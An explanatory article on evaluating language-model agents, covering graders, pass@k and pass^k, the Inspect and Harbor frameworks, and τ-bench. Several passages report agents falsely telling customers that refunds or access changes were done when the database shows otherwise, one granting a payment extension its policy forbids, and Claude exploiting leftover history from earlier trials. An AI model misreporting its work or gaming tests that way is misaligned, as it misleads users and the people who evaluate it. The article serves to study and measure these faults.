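# Evaluation and observability tools for language model agents: grading, scoring and production tracing

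## Tasks, graders and traces: how an agent is tested

A language model agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a task. It reads a request, calls a tool such as a database query, reads the result, and keeps calling tools until it produces a final answer. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and do research. Agents are harder to test than models that only answer questions, because they take many steps, change things outside the conversation and may take a different path on every run.

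Developers rely on three main kinds of tool. Evaluation frameworks run an agent on prepared tests and grade the results. Rubrics are written lists of criteria, often weighted, that guide the people or models grading work too open-ended for a program to check. Tracing systems record what an agent does once real people use it. A smaller group of tools searches those records for one fault at a time. The example of an agent handling a refund illustrates most of the terms these tools share.

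### A refund, step by step

Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* outlines a test in which a support agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. Suppose the shop owes the customer $80.

A *task* is one test with fixed inputs and success criteria. Here the inputs are the shop's policy, an opening complaint, and a database that holds an open support ticket and no refund. The main criterion is that the database ends with the ticket resolved and the $80 refund processed. A second language model usually plays the customer, working from a short brief and giving details when the agent asks. In *DuplexWorld* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, the same agent's success rate on a single attempt ranged from 27% to 58% when only the model playing the user changed.

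A model needs a *scaffold* to do things such as open a database. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, prompts and memory and runs the agent loop. A test score therefore measures the model and the scaffold together.

Each attempt at the task is a *trial*. Evaluators run several trials because model output varies from run to run. Each trial should start from a clean copy of the environment. Anthropic found that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the history of code changes left by earlier trials.

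In our refund trial, the agent verifies the customer's identity, looks up the order, calls the refund tool, and writes that the money is on its way. The complete record of the run (messages, tool calls, tool results and any visible reasoning) is the *transcript*. Tracing systems store this record as a *trace*, a tree of timed steps. Each step, such as a model call or a tool call, is a *span*. Husain and Shankar (2025) warn in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* that usage varies between vendors. Anthropic, for example, uses "trace" as another word for transcript.

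The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the trial ends. In the refund example, it is the contents of the refunds table. A *grader* is code, a model or a person that scores some part of the trial. In Inspect, an evaluation framework, graders are called scorers. Anthropic's sketch has four graders. The first checks the outcome for a resolved ticket and a processed refund. The second searches the tool calls for an identity check, a refund of no more than $100 and a confirmation. The third fails any conversation longer than ten turns. The fourth is a language model that checks the transcript for empathy, a clear explanation and answers based on the shop's policy. The evaluator decides whether a trial must pass all four graders or only reach a minimum weighted score.

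### What "your refund is done" proves

The model can generate the sentence "your refund is done" whether or not the refund was made. Only the refund tool can change the database, and the agent may never have called it. The call may also have returned an error or refunded the wrong order.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) includes full transcripts of failures from a benchmark of 507 simulated business tasks. In one, a bank employee with read-only access to an internal panel asks for write access. The tool returns an error because he already has an account there. The agent tells him it has updated his access, but the database is unchanged. In another, an agent working for an insurer looks up a customer's record, which shows two payment extensions in the past year, the maximum the policy allows. The agent grants a third, which breaks the rules even though every tool call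 succeeds and the closing message is accurate.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, collected 9,876 public runs on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and sorted the failed runs by their closing messages. In 45% of failed airline runs and 48% of failed retail runs, the agent claimed a success that the database contradicted. Advani sorted the messages by matching phrases, a crude method, but a manual check of 200 messages agreed with the labels 91.5% of the time. The share of false claims was only 3% in a telecom setting where the simulated user could also check the state of the system. Advani treats the user's ability to check as a hypothesis for the drop, and the evidence comes from only one setting.

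A grader that looks for tool calls instead of reassuring words can still pass many failed trials. Li and colleagues measured how many of 79,853 failed trials from 12 models would have appeared complete under a weaker check. About 85% ended cleanly, with a final message and no open question. About 81% had made at least one call that changes data, and 67% met both conditions and showed no error in the last tool response. Husain and Shankar likewise advise human reviewers to check the outcome, asking "Has an appointment been made?" rather than whether the tool call succeeded.

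Outcome checks can also pass an agent that handled the task badly. If the policy forbids the refund, the correct final state is the starting state, so an agent that does nothing will pass. One voice model in *DuplexWorld* reached the correct state in 34% to 42% of conversations in four of the benchmark's settings, while making no adequate tool call in most of them. An agent can also process the refund correctly and then misreport it to the customer. Li and colleagues check only the database on 477 of their 507 tasks, and they accept that a trial with this error may pass.

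### Code, models and people as graders

Code is the natural grader for the refund itself, because a few lines can compare the final database with the expected one and give the same result every time, quickly and at almost no cost. But code is also brittle. Anthropic describes a grader on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing scientific results, that rejected the answer 96.12 because it expected 96.124991... After researchers fixed this and other flaws in the benchmark and used a less restrictive scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%. Anthropic also advises against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, which is brittle because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designer did not foresee.

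A simple program can't tell whether the agent explained the refund clearly, so evaluators use a *model judge*, a language model that grades the agent's work, usually with a rubric. It can grade free text and tasks that have many good answers. It also costs more than code, may return different verdicts on the same transcript, and can grade a failed run as a success because the closing message sounds confident, as Advani found. Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each criterion and letting it answer "Unknown" when the transcript is inconclusive. Husain and Shankar say a trustworthy judge needs more than 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance, and they would use one only for faults that persist after the obvious fixes.

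Evaluators still calibrate model judges against human judgment. Human reviewers are slow and expensive, and they sometimes disagree. In the study by Li and colleagues, two reviewers independently labelled 120 messages and gave the same label to 114. Husain and Shankar suggest that most small and medium-sized companies give a single domain expert the final word on quality, which removes the disagreement but makes the evaluation depend on one person's view.

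Anthropic advises grading with code where possible, with models where necessary, and with people as an occasional check. But when *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed practitioners about the agents they had deployed, 74% of the 31 who answered on evaluation methods used human review, 52% used a model judge and 42% used rule-based checks. Many used more than one. The likely reason for the difference is that customer support, personnel questions and legal compliance seldom come with a test that a program can run.

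### Before release and after it

*Offline evaluation* scores an agent on prepared tasks, without real users. The evaluator wrote the refund task and so knows what the database should contain at the end. The tests can run after every change to a prompt or a model, and a failure harms nobody. But real customers may ask for things the evaluator didn't anticipate.

*Online evaluation* scores runs from real use, where nobody has written down the right answer in advance. The shop can still check its refunds table after each claimed refund, but the table alone will not show whether the customer was entitled to one. Husain and Shankar therefore expect teams to sample live runs and rely more on model judges, and to keep code checks that need little compute for the offline tests that run all the time. The scores usually come after the customer has received the reply. A check that runs earlier and can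 block the reply is called a guardrail, and it has to be fast and very rarely wrong.

Teams need both offline and live evaluation, because a failure found in live use can become a new offline task. Yet 15 of the 20 deployments that *Measuring Agents in Production* studied in depth had no prepared task set and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions on live traffic.

Offline tests serve two purposes. A *capability test* measures what an agent can do. Its pass rate should start low to leave room for improvement, although Anthropic warns that a task with no success in 100 trials is more often broken than hard. A *regression test* checks whether the agent can still do what it did before. Its pass rate should be close to 100%, and a drop means that a change has broken something. Once an agent reliably passes a capability task, the team can move that task into the regression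 suite.

Regression tests matter because switching to a better model does not always improve the product. Teams write prompts and scaffolds to suit how a particular model behaves, and some teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* kept old models running beside new ones because an upgrade would have broken their workflows. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies, and 63% reported low confidence in whether model updates improve their products.

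Published advice differs on when to write the tests. Anthropic recommends writing them for abilities the agent does not yet have, then improving the agent until it passes. Husain and Shankar generally advise against this because, in their view, nobody can foresee how a language model will fail. They recommend that teams read transcripts first and write tests for the errors they find. The two approaches partly overlap, since Anthropic also suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures.

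### Repeated trials

One run of a test suite is weak evidence of an agent's reliability. An agent that succeeds 98% of the time on each of 100 independent regression tasks will pass all 100 in a single run only about 13% of the time, so one failure does not prove that anything got worse.

Two measures make use of repeated trials. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. *pass^k* (say "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed; Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it for customer-service agents. If an evaluator runs a task n times and sees c successes, the estimates are:

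pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, and is zero when b is larger than a. Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 7 of 10 trials, and k is 3. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to pick three of the ten trials. Only one of these picks contains only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 1/120, or about 0.99. Another C(7, 3) = 35 picks contain only successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or about 0.29. For a whole suite, the evaluator averages these values over the tasks.

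A simpler method would treat the observed 70% as the true success rate and calculate pass@3 as 1 − 0.3³ ≈ 0.97 and pass^3 as 0.7³ ≈ 0.34. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k. It also overestimates pass^k. Li and colleagues still use it for pass^k, because the unbiased formula gives zero to every task with fewer than k successes and so cannot separate weak agents on hard tasks. They report a pass^20 of 30.6% for GPT-5.4, although it solved 25.2% of the tasks in all 20 trials.

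An average success rate can hide very different agents. Imagine one agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest, and another that has an even chance on every task. Both pass 50% of trials. The first has a pass^3 of 50% and the second of 12.5%, while on pass@3 the second leads by 87.5% to 50%. Real models differ in the same way. These are results from Li and colleagues, who gave each model 20 trials on each of 507 tasks:

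| Model | Trials passed | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 perform about equally well on average. A company that wants the same correct refund every time would still have good reason to prefer Claude Opus 5.

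Which measure to use depends on the product. pass@k suits a tool that can make several attempts and recognise a good one, such as a coding assistant that runs its candidate programs through a set of tests. A refund agent acts on a real account at the first try and may pay the wrong person if it fails, so pass^k is the better guide for it.

### Measuring the graders

Some tools, called *narrow diagnostic instruments*, detect or locate one kind of fault or behaviour and give no overall score. One type is the *scanner*, an automated check that searches transcripts for one pattern or behaviour, such as an agent claiming to have issued a refund with no earlier refund call. Like model judges, these instruments make mistakes, which are usually measured by comparing their labels with human labels.

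Li and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on their simulated customers, who were supposed to stick to the facts in their brief. Two model judges labelled 19,390 customer messages, flagging those with unsupported or contradictory claims. Human reviewers then labelled 60 of the flagged messages and 60 of the cleared ones without seeing the judges' labels. The counts for one reviewer were:

| | Reviewer found a fault | Reviewer found no fault |
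|---|---|---|
| Judges flagged the message | 32 (true positives) | 28 (false positives) |
| Judges cleared the message | 0 (false negatives) | 60 (true negatives) |

*Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, here 32 out of 60, or 53%. *Recall* is the share of real faults that the judges flagged, here 32 out of 32, or 100%. *Specificity* is the share of sound messages that they did not flag, here 60 out of 88, or 68%. *F1* combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives 0.70. Husain and Shankar ask for recall and specificity when they validate a judge, but call them the true positive rate and true negative rate.

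The sample's perfect recall may not hold for the full set. The sample had equal numbers of flagged and cleared messages, whereas in the full set the judges flagged 1,227 and cleared 18,106. Finding no misses among 60 cleared messages is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of up to 6%. At that rate, the judges would have missed nearly 1,100 faults in the full set and correctly flagged about 650, so recall would be below 40%. Specificity, by contrast, rises to about 97% in the full set. The precision estimate carries over because it depends only on the flagged messages.

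Raising recall usually lowers precision, and the person who sets the threshold chooses the balance. Advani trained a small text classifier to find false claims of success. When it flagged 5% of runs, precision was 72% and recall was 51%. At 10% the figures were 50% and 72%, and at 20% they were 31% and 89%. F1 is about 0.6 at the first two settings, but a reviewer would see far more false alarms at the second.

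Rare faults make this worse. Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs contain a false refund claim, and a scanner has 90% recall and 95% specificity. It will flag 90 of the 100 bad runs and 495 of the 9,900 good ones, so only 15% of its flags are correct. The scanner can still serve to estimate how common the fault is. Husain and Shankar point out that a judge's known error rates allow a correction, and the standard one is:

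true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

The scanner flagged 5.85% of the runs, nearly six times the real share. Putting 0.0585, 0.95 and 0.90 into the formula gives 0.0085 / 0.85, or 1%, which is the real share.

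## Inspect: a framework for running and scoring tests

Inspect is an open-source Python framework that automates running and scoring tests. Running the refund test by hand would be slow, because someone would have to reset the shop's database, start the agent, carry out its tool calls, stop it if it got stuck, pass the result to the graders, and repeat all of this for each trial. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, released Inspect in May 2024 and develops it with Meridian Labs, which also builds add-on packages for it.

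Some of Inspect's terms differ from the ones used so far. In Inspect, a "Task" is a whole test suite, a "sample" is one test in that suite, and an "epoch" is one pass through all the samples. Running ten epochs therefore gives ten trials of each sample.

### A refund test in code

A Task has three main parts, according to UK AISI's *Inspect*, the framework's guide: the dataset, which holds the samples; the solver, which attempts them; and the scorer, which grades the results. A simple refund test, in which the customer writes only one message, could look like this (without the import lines):

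```python
@task
def refunds():
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("refunds.json"),
        solver=react(tools=[look_up_order(), issue_refund()]),
        sandbox="docker",
        message_limit=40,
        time_limit=15 * 60,
        scorer=refund_in_database(),
        epochs=Epochs(10, ["mean", "pass_k_3"]),
    )
```

- `@task` registers the function so that the command `inspect eval refunds.py` can find it. The evaluator names the model on the command line, so the same file can test any model.
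- `dataset` loads the samples from a file. Each has an input, here the customer's complaint, and a target, here the order number and amount that the refunds table should contain at the end.
- `solver` is what produces the answer. `react()` is Inspect's built-in agent, which runs the usual loop of model and tool calls until the model submits an answer. The two tools are Python functions that the evaluator has to write.
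- `sandbox` gives each trial its own Docker container, an isolated environment that holds the shop's database.
- The two limits stop the agent after 40 messages or 15 minutes.
- `scorer` names the grader.
- `epochs` asks for ten trials of each sample and two ways of summarising them.

### Tools, containers and limits

When a trial starts, Inspect creates the container, copies in any files the sample needs, and sends the model the complaint and a description of the tools. Inspect calls the model from the evaluator's computer, but the tools run their commands inside the container. A model that deletes files or runs harmful code should therefore damage only the container. Fresh containers also prevent the problem Anthropic found in its internal tests, where Claude could read what earlier trials had left behind.

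This isolation depends on software that still has flaws. UK AISI's *Changelog* records two relevant changes in October 2026. One made Docker containers block write access to the host computer's folders by default. The other fixed a function that unpacked archives on the host even though the agent controlled their contents.

Agents sometimes get stuck and would keep going forever if nothing stopped them. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* describes limits on clock time, working time, messages, model calls, tokens and cost. Working time excludes time spent waiting, for example when a provider is too busy to accept a request. The working time recorded can be too low, so UK AISI advises setting a clock-time limit as well.

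Token limits are easy to set too low, because an agent usually resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. If the conversation grows by 1,000 tokens per step, the agent will pass a limit of 500,000 tokens on its 32nd model call, when the conversation is only 32,000 tokens long. Inspect can avoid this by counting only the tokens that the model writes.

When an agent reaches a limit, Inspect stops it and scores its work so far rather than treating this as an error. UK AISI says this work is nearly always incorrect. The limits therefore affect scores, because a slow agent can fail a task it would have solved with more time.

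### Three ways to score

Once the agent stops, Inspect passes the target and the record of the run to the scorer. The simplest scorers compare text. In UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*, `includes()` accepts an answer if the target appears anywhere in it, `match()` looks for the target at the end of the answer by default, and `exact()` requires the whole answer to match. `includes()` works well for capture-the-flag tests, in which an agent has to find a string hidden in a computer system, because an agent is very unlikely to write that string by chance. It works less well for ordinary words, since the answer "It is not Paris" passes if the target is "Paris". When comparing numbers, `match()` can ignore currency signs and thousands separators, but it does not treat "60%" as equal to 60.

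The second kind uses a model judge. `model_graded_qa()` sends the question, the answer and the grading criterion to a model and searches the reply for "GRADE: C" (correct) or "GRADE: I" (incorrect). UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* documents two defaults that could mislead an evaluator. First, from the conversation, the judge receives only the original question and the final answer. In the refund test, it would get "your refund is done" but no record of whether the agent called the refund tool. An option adds the full conversation. Second, if the evaluator names no judge, the model under test grades itself. Inspect can also combine several judges, and a verdict then needs more than half of their votes. PaperBench, discussed later, provides evidence on how accurate model judges are.

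The third kind is custom code, which can look inside the container. The refund test needs a scorer like this:

```python
@scorer(metrics=[accuracy(), stderr()])
def refund_in_database():
    async def score(state, target):
        result = await sandbox().exec(
            ["sqlite3", "shop.db", "SELECT order_id, amount FROM refunds"]
        )
        if not result.success:
            raise RuntimeError(result.stderr)
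        rows = result.stdout.strip()
        correct = rows == target.text
        return Score(value=CORRECT if correct else INCORRECT, answer=rows)
    return score
```

It queries the refunds table, compares the rows with the target, and returns a verdict and the rows it found. The `state` argument contains the conversation, so a stricter version could also check that the agent verified the customer's identity before paying. Custom code can also be less strict than the built-in scorers. An example in UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* accepts any number within 1% of the target, so it would have accepted the answer 96.12 that the CORE-Bench grader rejected.

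The scorer above raises an error if the query fails, because a broken database is not the agent's fault. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* separates three results:

- A wrong answer counts as 0. This includes an answer in the wrong format.
- An error, such as a crashed container, produces no score.
- An "unscored" result means that the scorer ran but reached no verdict, for example because the judge's reply contained no readable grade.

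UK AISI gives an example with four samples: one correct, one incorrect, one with a scoring error and one with an unreadable grade. If the evaluator has set Inspect to continue after errors (by default, the first error ends the run), it reports an accuracy of 50% because it counts only the first two samples. Excluding the failures is fairer to the agent than counting them as wrong answers, but it can also make the agent look better than it is. If a judge tends to fail on long, confused answers, those answers drop out of the average. The log records how many samples received a score, which readers should check alongside the accuracy.

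### From ten trials to one score

With several trials per sample, Inspect first reduces each sample's results to one number. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* lists the available methods, called reducers. They give very different results for a refund agent that succeeds in 7 of 10 trials:

| Reducer | Meaning | Score for this sample |
|---|---|---|
| `mean` (default) | average | 0.70 |
| `mode` | most common result | 1 |
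| `max` | best result | 1 |
| `at_least_8` | 1 if at least 8 trials succeed | 0 |
| `pass_at_3` | chance that at least one of 3 trials succeeds | 0.99 |
| `pass_k_3` | chance that all 3 trials succeed | 0.29 |

The last two reducers use the unbiased formulas for pass@k and pass^k. With `mode` or `max`, an agent that gets three out of ten refunds wrong receives a perfect score on the sample, so a published score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also names the reducer.

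Inspect then averages these numbers over all samples and calculates a standard error, which estimates how far the average might be off by chance:

standard error = s / √n

Here n is the number of samples and s is the standard deviation of their scores. If an agent passes 70 of 100 samples in one trial each, s is about 0.46 and the standard error is 0.046. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 79%.

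Extra trials only partly reduce this uncertainty. In the earlier example, one agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest, while the other has an even chance on every task. With 100 samples and one trial each, both have a standard error of about 0.05. With ten trials each, it falls to about 0.016 for the second agent but stays at 0.05 for the first. Repeating the same tasks gives no information about how the first agent would do on different ones, so only adding tasks would reduce its standard error.

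The formula also assumes that the samples are independent. Suppose the 100 samples are 20 refund cases, each worded in five ways, and the agent either passes all five versions of a case or fails all five. The test then contains only 20 independent results. Inspect can group related samples with an option such as `stderr(cluster="case")`, which raises the standard error in this example from 0.046 to about 0.10.

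The formula fails for perfect scores. An agent that passes all 20 samples in a test has a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about its ability. For pass-or-fail scores, UK AISI recommends the Wilson interval, which still works for small samples and extreme results. For this agent, the interval runs from 84% to 100%.

### Running an outside agent

Many teams want to test a finished product that has its own scaffold, such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Inspect connects to such agents through a "bridge" that redirects their model calls. UK AISI's *Agent Bridge* describes two versions, the simpler of which runs a Python agent in the same process as Inspect. The agent can then reach the host computer's files and network, and UK AISI warns against using this version with adversarial models.

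The other version keeps the agent in the container:

1. The evaluator installs the agent in the container and tells it to send its model requests to a local address.
2. A small proxy server at that address receives each request and passes it to Inspect.
3. Inspect sends the request to the model under test, records the exchange and returns the reply.
4. The agent acts on the reply with its own tools, inside the container.
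5. When the agent finishes, the scorer grades the result as usual.

Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE* packages Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI in this way, so an evaluator only has to write `solver=claude_code()`.

The bridge also changes how the agent behaves. It withholds tools that run on the model provider's servers, such as web search, because they would bypass the container's network restrictions. It ignores the agent's own values for settings such as temperature and reasoning effort, since the agent's developers may have chosen them for a different model. It also sends all model calls to the model under test, even though Claude Code normally uses a smaller model for some background work. The evaluator can override each of these behaviors, but a score obtained with the defaults may not reflect the performance that customers of the product would see.

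### What the log keeps

Inspect writes a log file for every run. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, the log includes the model and settings, each sample's input and target, the conversation, the scores, any errors and the number of tokens used. By default, Inspect saves the raw requests to the model provider only for the first few calls and for failed ones. A release on 28 October 2026 fixed a flaw that let an agent's commands bypass the recording.

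If a run is interrupted, Inspect can resume it from the log without repeating the finished samples. It can also export the settings for a new run. An evaluator who finds a grading mistake can correct the score by hand, and the log keeps the old score, the editor's name and the reason for the change. Other tools, such as Inspect Scout, can search the finished transcripts for particular behaviours.

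The log also allows *rescoring*, since it contains the conversation and the target, which are all most scorers need. The command `inspect score`, described in UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, applies a new scorer to a saved log without running the agent again. By default it adds the new scores and keeps the old ones. This can save a lot of money, because running the agent usually costs far more than grading it. A team that discovers an overly strict grader, like the one on CORE-Bench, can fix it and regrade all the old runs. Rescoring is also a good way to compare model judges, because when they grade the same transcripts, differences in their verdicts can't come from differences in the agent's behaviour.

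One big limitation of rescoring is that the log does not preserve the container. `refund_in_database()` queries a live database, so it can't run again once Inspect has deleted the container. But the scorer saves the rows it found, and a short script could compare those with a corrected target. Evaluators who write scorers like this should save anything a later grader might need.

Rescoring someone else's log is also a security risk because the log can name code for Inspect to run. UK AISI's *inspect score* advises rescoring only logs from a trusted source.

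### Who maintains and uses Inspect

UK AISI published eleven releases of Inspect between 6 and 31 October 2026, ending with version 0.3.287, and some of the changes can affect results. One release fixed two text scorers that could give full marks when the target contained nothing they could compare. Another changed the order of text and images in some prompts, which might shift scores, according to the release notes. Evaluators who compare results over time should therefore record which version they used.

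A companion library, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations, including many well-known benchmarks. UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists projects that build on the framework, including Control Arena, for experiments on monitoring and controlling AI systems, and Inspect Petri, for testing ideas about a model's alignment. The tidyverse project, which makes software for the statistical language R, uses Inspect SWE to let R users test Claude Code and Codex.

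METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of advanced AI models, built Hawk, an open-source platform for running Inspect at a larger scale. A researcher lists the tasks, agents and models in a configuration file, and Hawk runs them on a cluster managed by Kubernetes, which spreads containers over many machines. Large studies need this kind of platform. Giving one model 20 trials on each of 507 tasks, as Li and colleagues did, takes 10,140 runs.

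### Harbor's test scripts

Harbor is a framework from the team behind Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work at the command line. The team released Harbor in November 2025 alongside Terminal-Bench 2.0. People had been using the first Terminal-Bench to build their own tests and train models, and Harbor was meant to make that easier. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, each a complete job such as compiling code, training a model or configuring a system.

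A Harbor task is a folder of ordinary files, which Harbor's *Task Structure* describes:

| File | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `instruction.md` | the request that the agent reads |
| `task.toml` | time limits, memory, internet access and other settings |
| `environment/Dockerfile` | instructions for building the container |
| `solution/solve.sh` | a reference solution (optional) |
| `tests/test.sh` | the script that grades the result |

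Harbor starts the container and gives the agent the instruction. It then copies in the tests and runs `test.sh`, which must write a number to a reward file, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. A script for the refund test could look like this:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
rows=$(sqlite3 /app/shop.db "SELECT order_id, amount FROM refunds")
reward=0
if [ "$rows" = "1042|80" ]; then reward=1; fi
echo "$reward" > /logs/verifier/reward.txt
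```

A script can also report several numbers, such as accuracy and running time. The current format fixes some problems with the original Terminal-Bench format. According to Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench*, task authors sometimes accidentally copied the tests into the container image, where an agent could have read them. Harbor now keeps the tests in a separate folder. Each Harbor task also produces its own score, instead of relying on code in the Terminal-Bench repository to turn test output into one.

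This makes Harbor tasks easy to share. An author can write the tests in any programming language, and other frameworks can run the same folder. Meridian Labs has a package that runs Harbor tasks in Inspect, and its *Task Format* shows how the package turns each folder into a sample and `test.sh` into a scorer. Harbor also comes with many popular coding agents and can run trials in parallel on cloud services.

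But a test script can usually check only the files that the agent leaves behind. The refund script can't check whether the agent verified the customer's identity unless one of the tools wrote that to a file. An Inspect scorer can check this directly because it receives the conversation. Harbor's simple scripts can also score a broken test as a wrong answer. If the database query above fails, `rows` is empty and the agent gets 0. The script's author has to anticipate this and add a check. An Inspect scorer needs a similar check, but the framework then keeps the error separate from the score.

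Inspect is therefore the better fit for a refund agent, which has to follow rules during the conversation. Harbor suits jobs where the final files show whether the agent succeeded, such as repairing a program. Inspect is flexible, but its tests are harder to use elsewhere because they are Python code written for one framework.

### When the test itself is wrong

Neither framework can check whether a task is fair or a grader is correct. This is hard to get right, even for experienced authors. For example, one task in the first version of Terminal-Bench required agents to download a YouTube video. YouTube kept changing its protection against bots, so a solution that worked one day could fail the next, according to the announcement of version 2.0 (Terminal-Bench, 2025).

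People had checked every task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, but a later audit using automated checks and a model judge found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, or 31% (*Benchmarks as Software*). Terminal-Bench (2026) sorted the faults into three groups when it released the corrected version 2.1 that May. Nine tasks relied on outside software or websites that had since changed. Eight gave agents too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach. In others, the instructions didn't match the tests. For example, one task asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests checked for the output of a different system, Spark SQL.

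After the corrections, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points. Their ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the old and new versions (1 would mean an identical order). The faulty benchmark was still useful for choosing between agents, but it understated what they could do. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that every task in the corrected version has been solved at least once. The top score it lists for a single agent is 87.4%, which GPT-6 Astra reached with Codex CLI in September 2026.

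A reference solution catches only some of these faults. If `solve.sh` passes, the task is solvable and the tests accept at least one answer. The tests may still reject other valid answers or accept wrong ones. For example, an author who knows that the tests expect Spark SQL can write a solution that passes, while an agent that follows the instructions fails.

Time limits can distort scores even when the tests are correct. The audit also compared two scaffolds, Codex CLI and Terminal-Bench's own Terminus 2, using the same OpenAI models. Accuracy was up to 29.9 points lower with Terminus 2, but the gap closed when the agents had more time, which suggests that much of it was due to speed. Meridian Labs' package ignores the agent time limit set in a Harbor task, so the same task can be easier in Inspect than in Harbor.

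Good tasks also go out of date. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Two had become too easy, since all the latest models solved them in five out of five attempts. Two had solutions that anyone could find online, two led models to refuse, and two had problems that the team could not resolve.

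## τ-Bench Airline: grading by the final outcome

τ-Bench Airline is a set of 50 tasks in which an agent works on an airline's customer service desk and a second language model plays the customer. The grader compares the airline's database at the end of the conversation with the one that a correct agent would have left behind. Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents, released the test in June 2024 as part of τ-bench, which also covers a retail shop. Two teams have since checked the airline tasks one by one, and each found faults in about half of them.

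### The policy, the tools and the customer

Yao and colleagues invented an airline with 500 customers, 300 flights between 20 US cities and 2,000 reservations. The agent gets a policy document and 13 tools, six of which can change the database. The policy covers payment methods, free bags, changes and cancellations, and some rules depend on the customer's membership tier and cabin. For example, a customer can't change a basic economy ticket but can cancel it within 24 hours of booking. A good agent will refuse the change and offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one.

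The tools enforce only some of these rules. The booking tool rejects a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but the agent has to work out for itself how many bags the customer must pay for.

The simulated customer (GPT-4 in the original benchmark) follows written instructions hidden from the agent and can't see the agent's tool calls. Because a model writes the customer's messages, their wording varies between trials while the request stays the same, so pass^k also tests whether the agent can handle different phrasings.

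This kind of grading only works if each task has a single correct final database. If the instructions didn't say how the customer wanted to pay, the customer might choose a different card in each trial. Yao and colleagues tried to prevent this by running each task with GPT-4 Turbo, reading the transcript and rewriting the instructions until they saw no ambiguity.

### One booking, from request to verdict

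*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes the customer's instructions for one airline task. Sophia Silva wants to fly from Chicago to Philadelphia on 26 May, on the same flight she booked for 10 May, but she doesn't know the flight number. She wants to bring Kevin Smith if the total is no more than $500, and will otherwise travel alone. She has no bags, doesn't want insurance, and will pay only with one of her travel certificates.

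A successful trial could go like this (the prices are invented):

1. Sophia asks for the same flight as on 10 May.
2. The agent looks up her profile and past reservations to find the flight number.
3. It searches for flights on 26 May and finds economy seats at $170 each.
4. Two seats cost $340, which is within her limit, so the agent offers to book both passengers.
5. Sophia chooses a certificate. The agent checks that it covers the price, lists the details and asks her to confirm.
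6. She says yes, and the agent calls the booking tool.
7. The model playing Sophia writes a stop marker, which ends the conversation.

The task's author has written down the calls that should change the database, in this case a single booking. The grader compares the database that these calls would produce with the one the agent left. Some tasks also list facts that the agent must tell the customer, such as an amount of money, and the grader searches the agent's messages for that text. The score is the product of the two checks:

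reward = (database matches) × (required facts appear)

Each check scores 0 or 1, with no partial credit. An agent that books only Sophia gets 0, and so does one that books both passengers but adds insurance. The agent can search in any order and use any wording. *Agent-Diff* (2026) applies a similar method to 224 tasks in workplace software, grading the changes an agent makes to the system.

An agent that books the flight without waiting for Sophia's "yes" also gets full marks, although the policy requires her confirmation. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but accept it to keep grading fast and consistent.

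### What the successors changed

In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 35% of the airline tasks. Sierra has since replaced the original twice. τ²-bench, released in June 2025, revised the airline tasks and added more kinds of check, including whether the agent made required tool calls and whether statements about the conversation are true, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue". It also added a telecom domain in which the customer has tools too, such as one that turns off airplane mode on a simulated phone.

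A program generates the telecom tasks from small parts. Each part contains code that creates a problem, the steps that solve it, and a check that the problem is gone. The program runs all of these before it accepts a task and confirms that the problem persists until every step is complete. This prevents many of the mistakes people make when they write answers by hand.

The simulated customer is harder to get right. Barres and colleagues had two people review each of a set of conversations and look for messages that broke the customer's instructions or made no sense. They called an error critical if it made the task impossible to complete:

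| Domain | Conversations with any customer error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 16% | 6% |

Critical errors limit the highest score an agent can get. If 13% of airline trials are impossible to pass, even a perfect agent can pass only 87%. The effect on pass^5 can be much larger. If the errors occur at random, a perfect agent will pass all five trials of a task only about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom figures to the customer's tools, which report the state of the phone and leave the model playing the customer less to make up.

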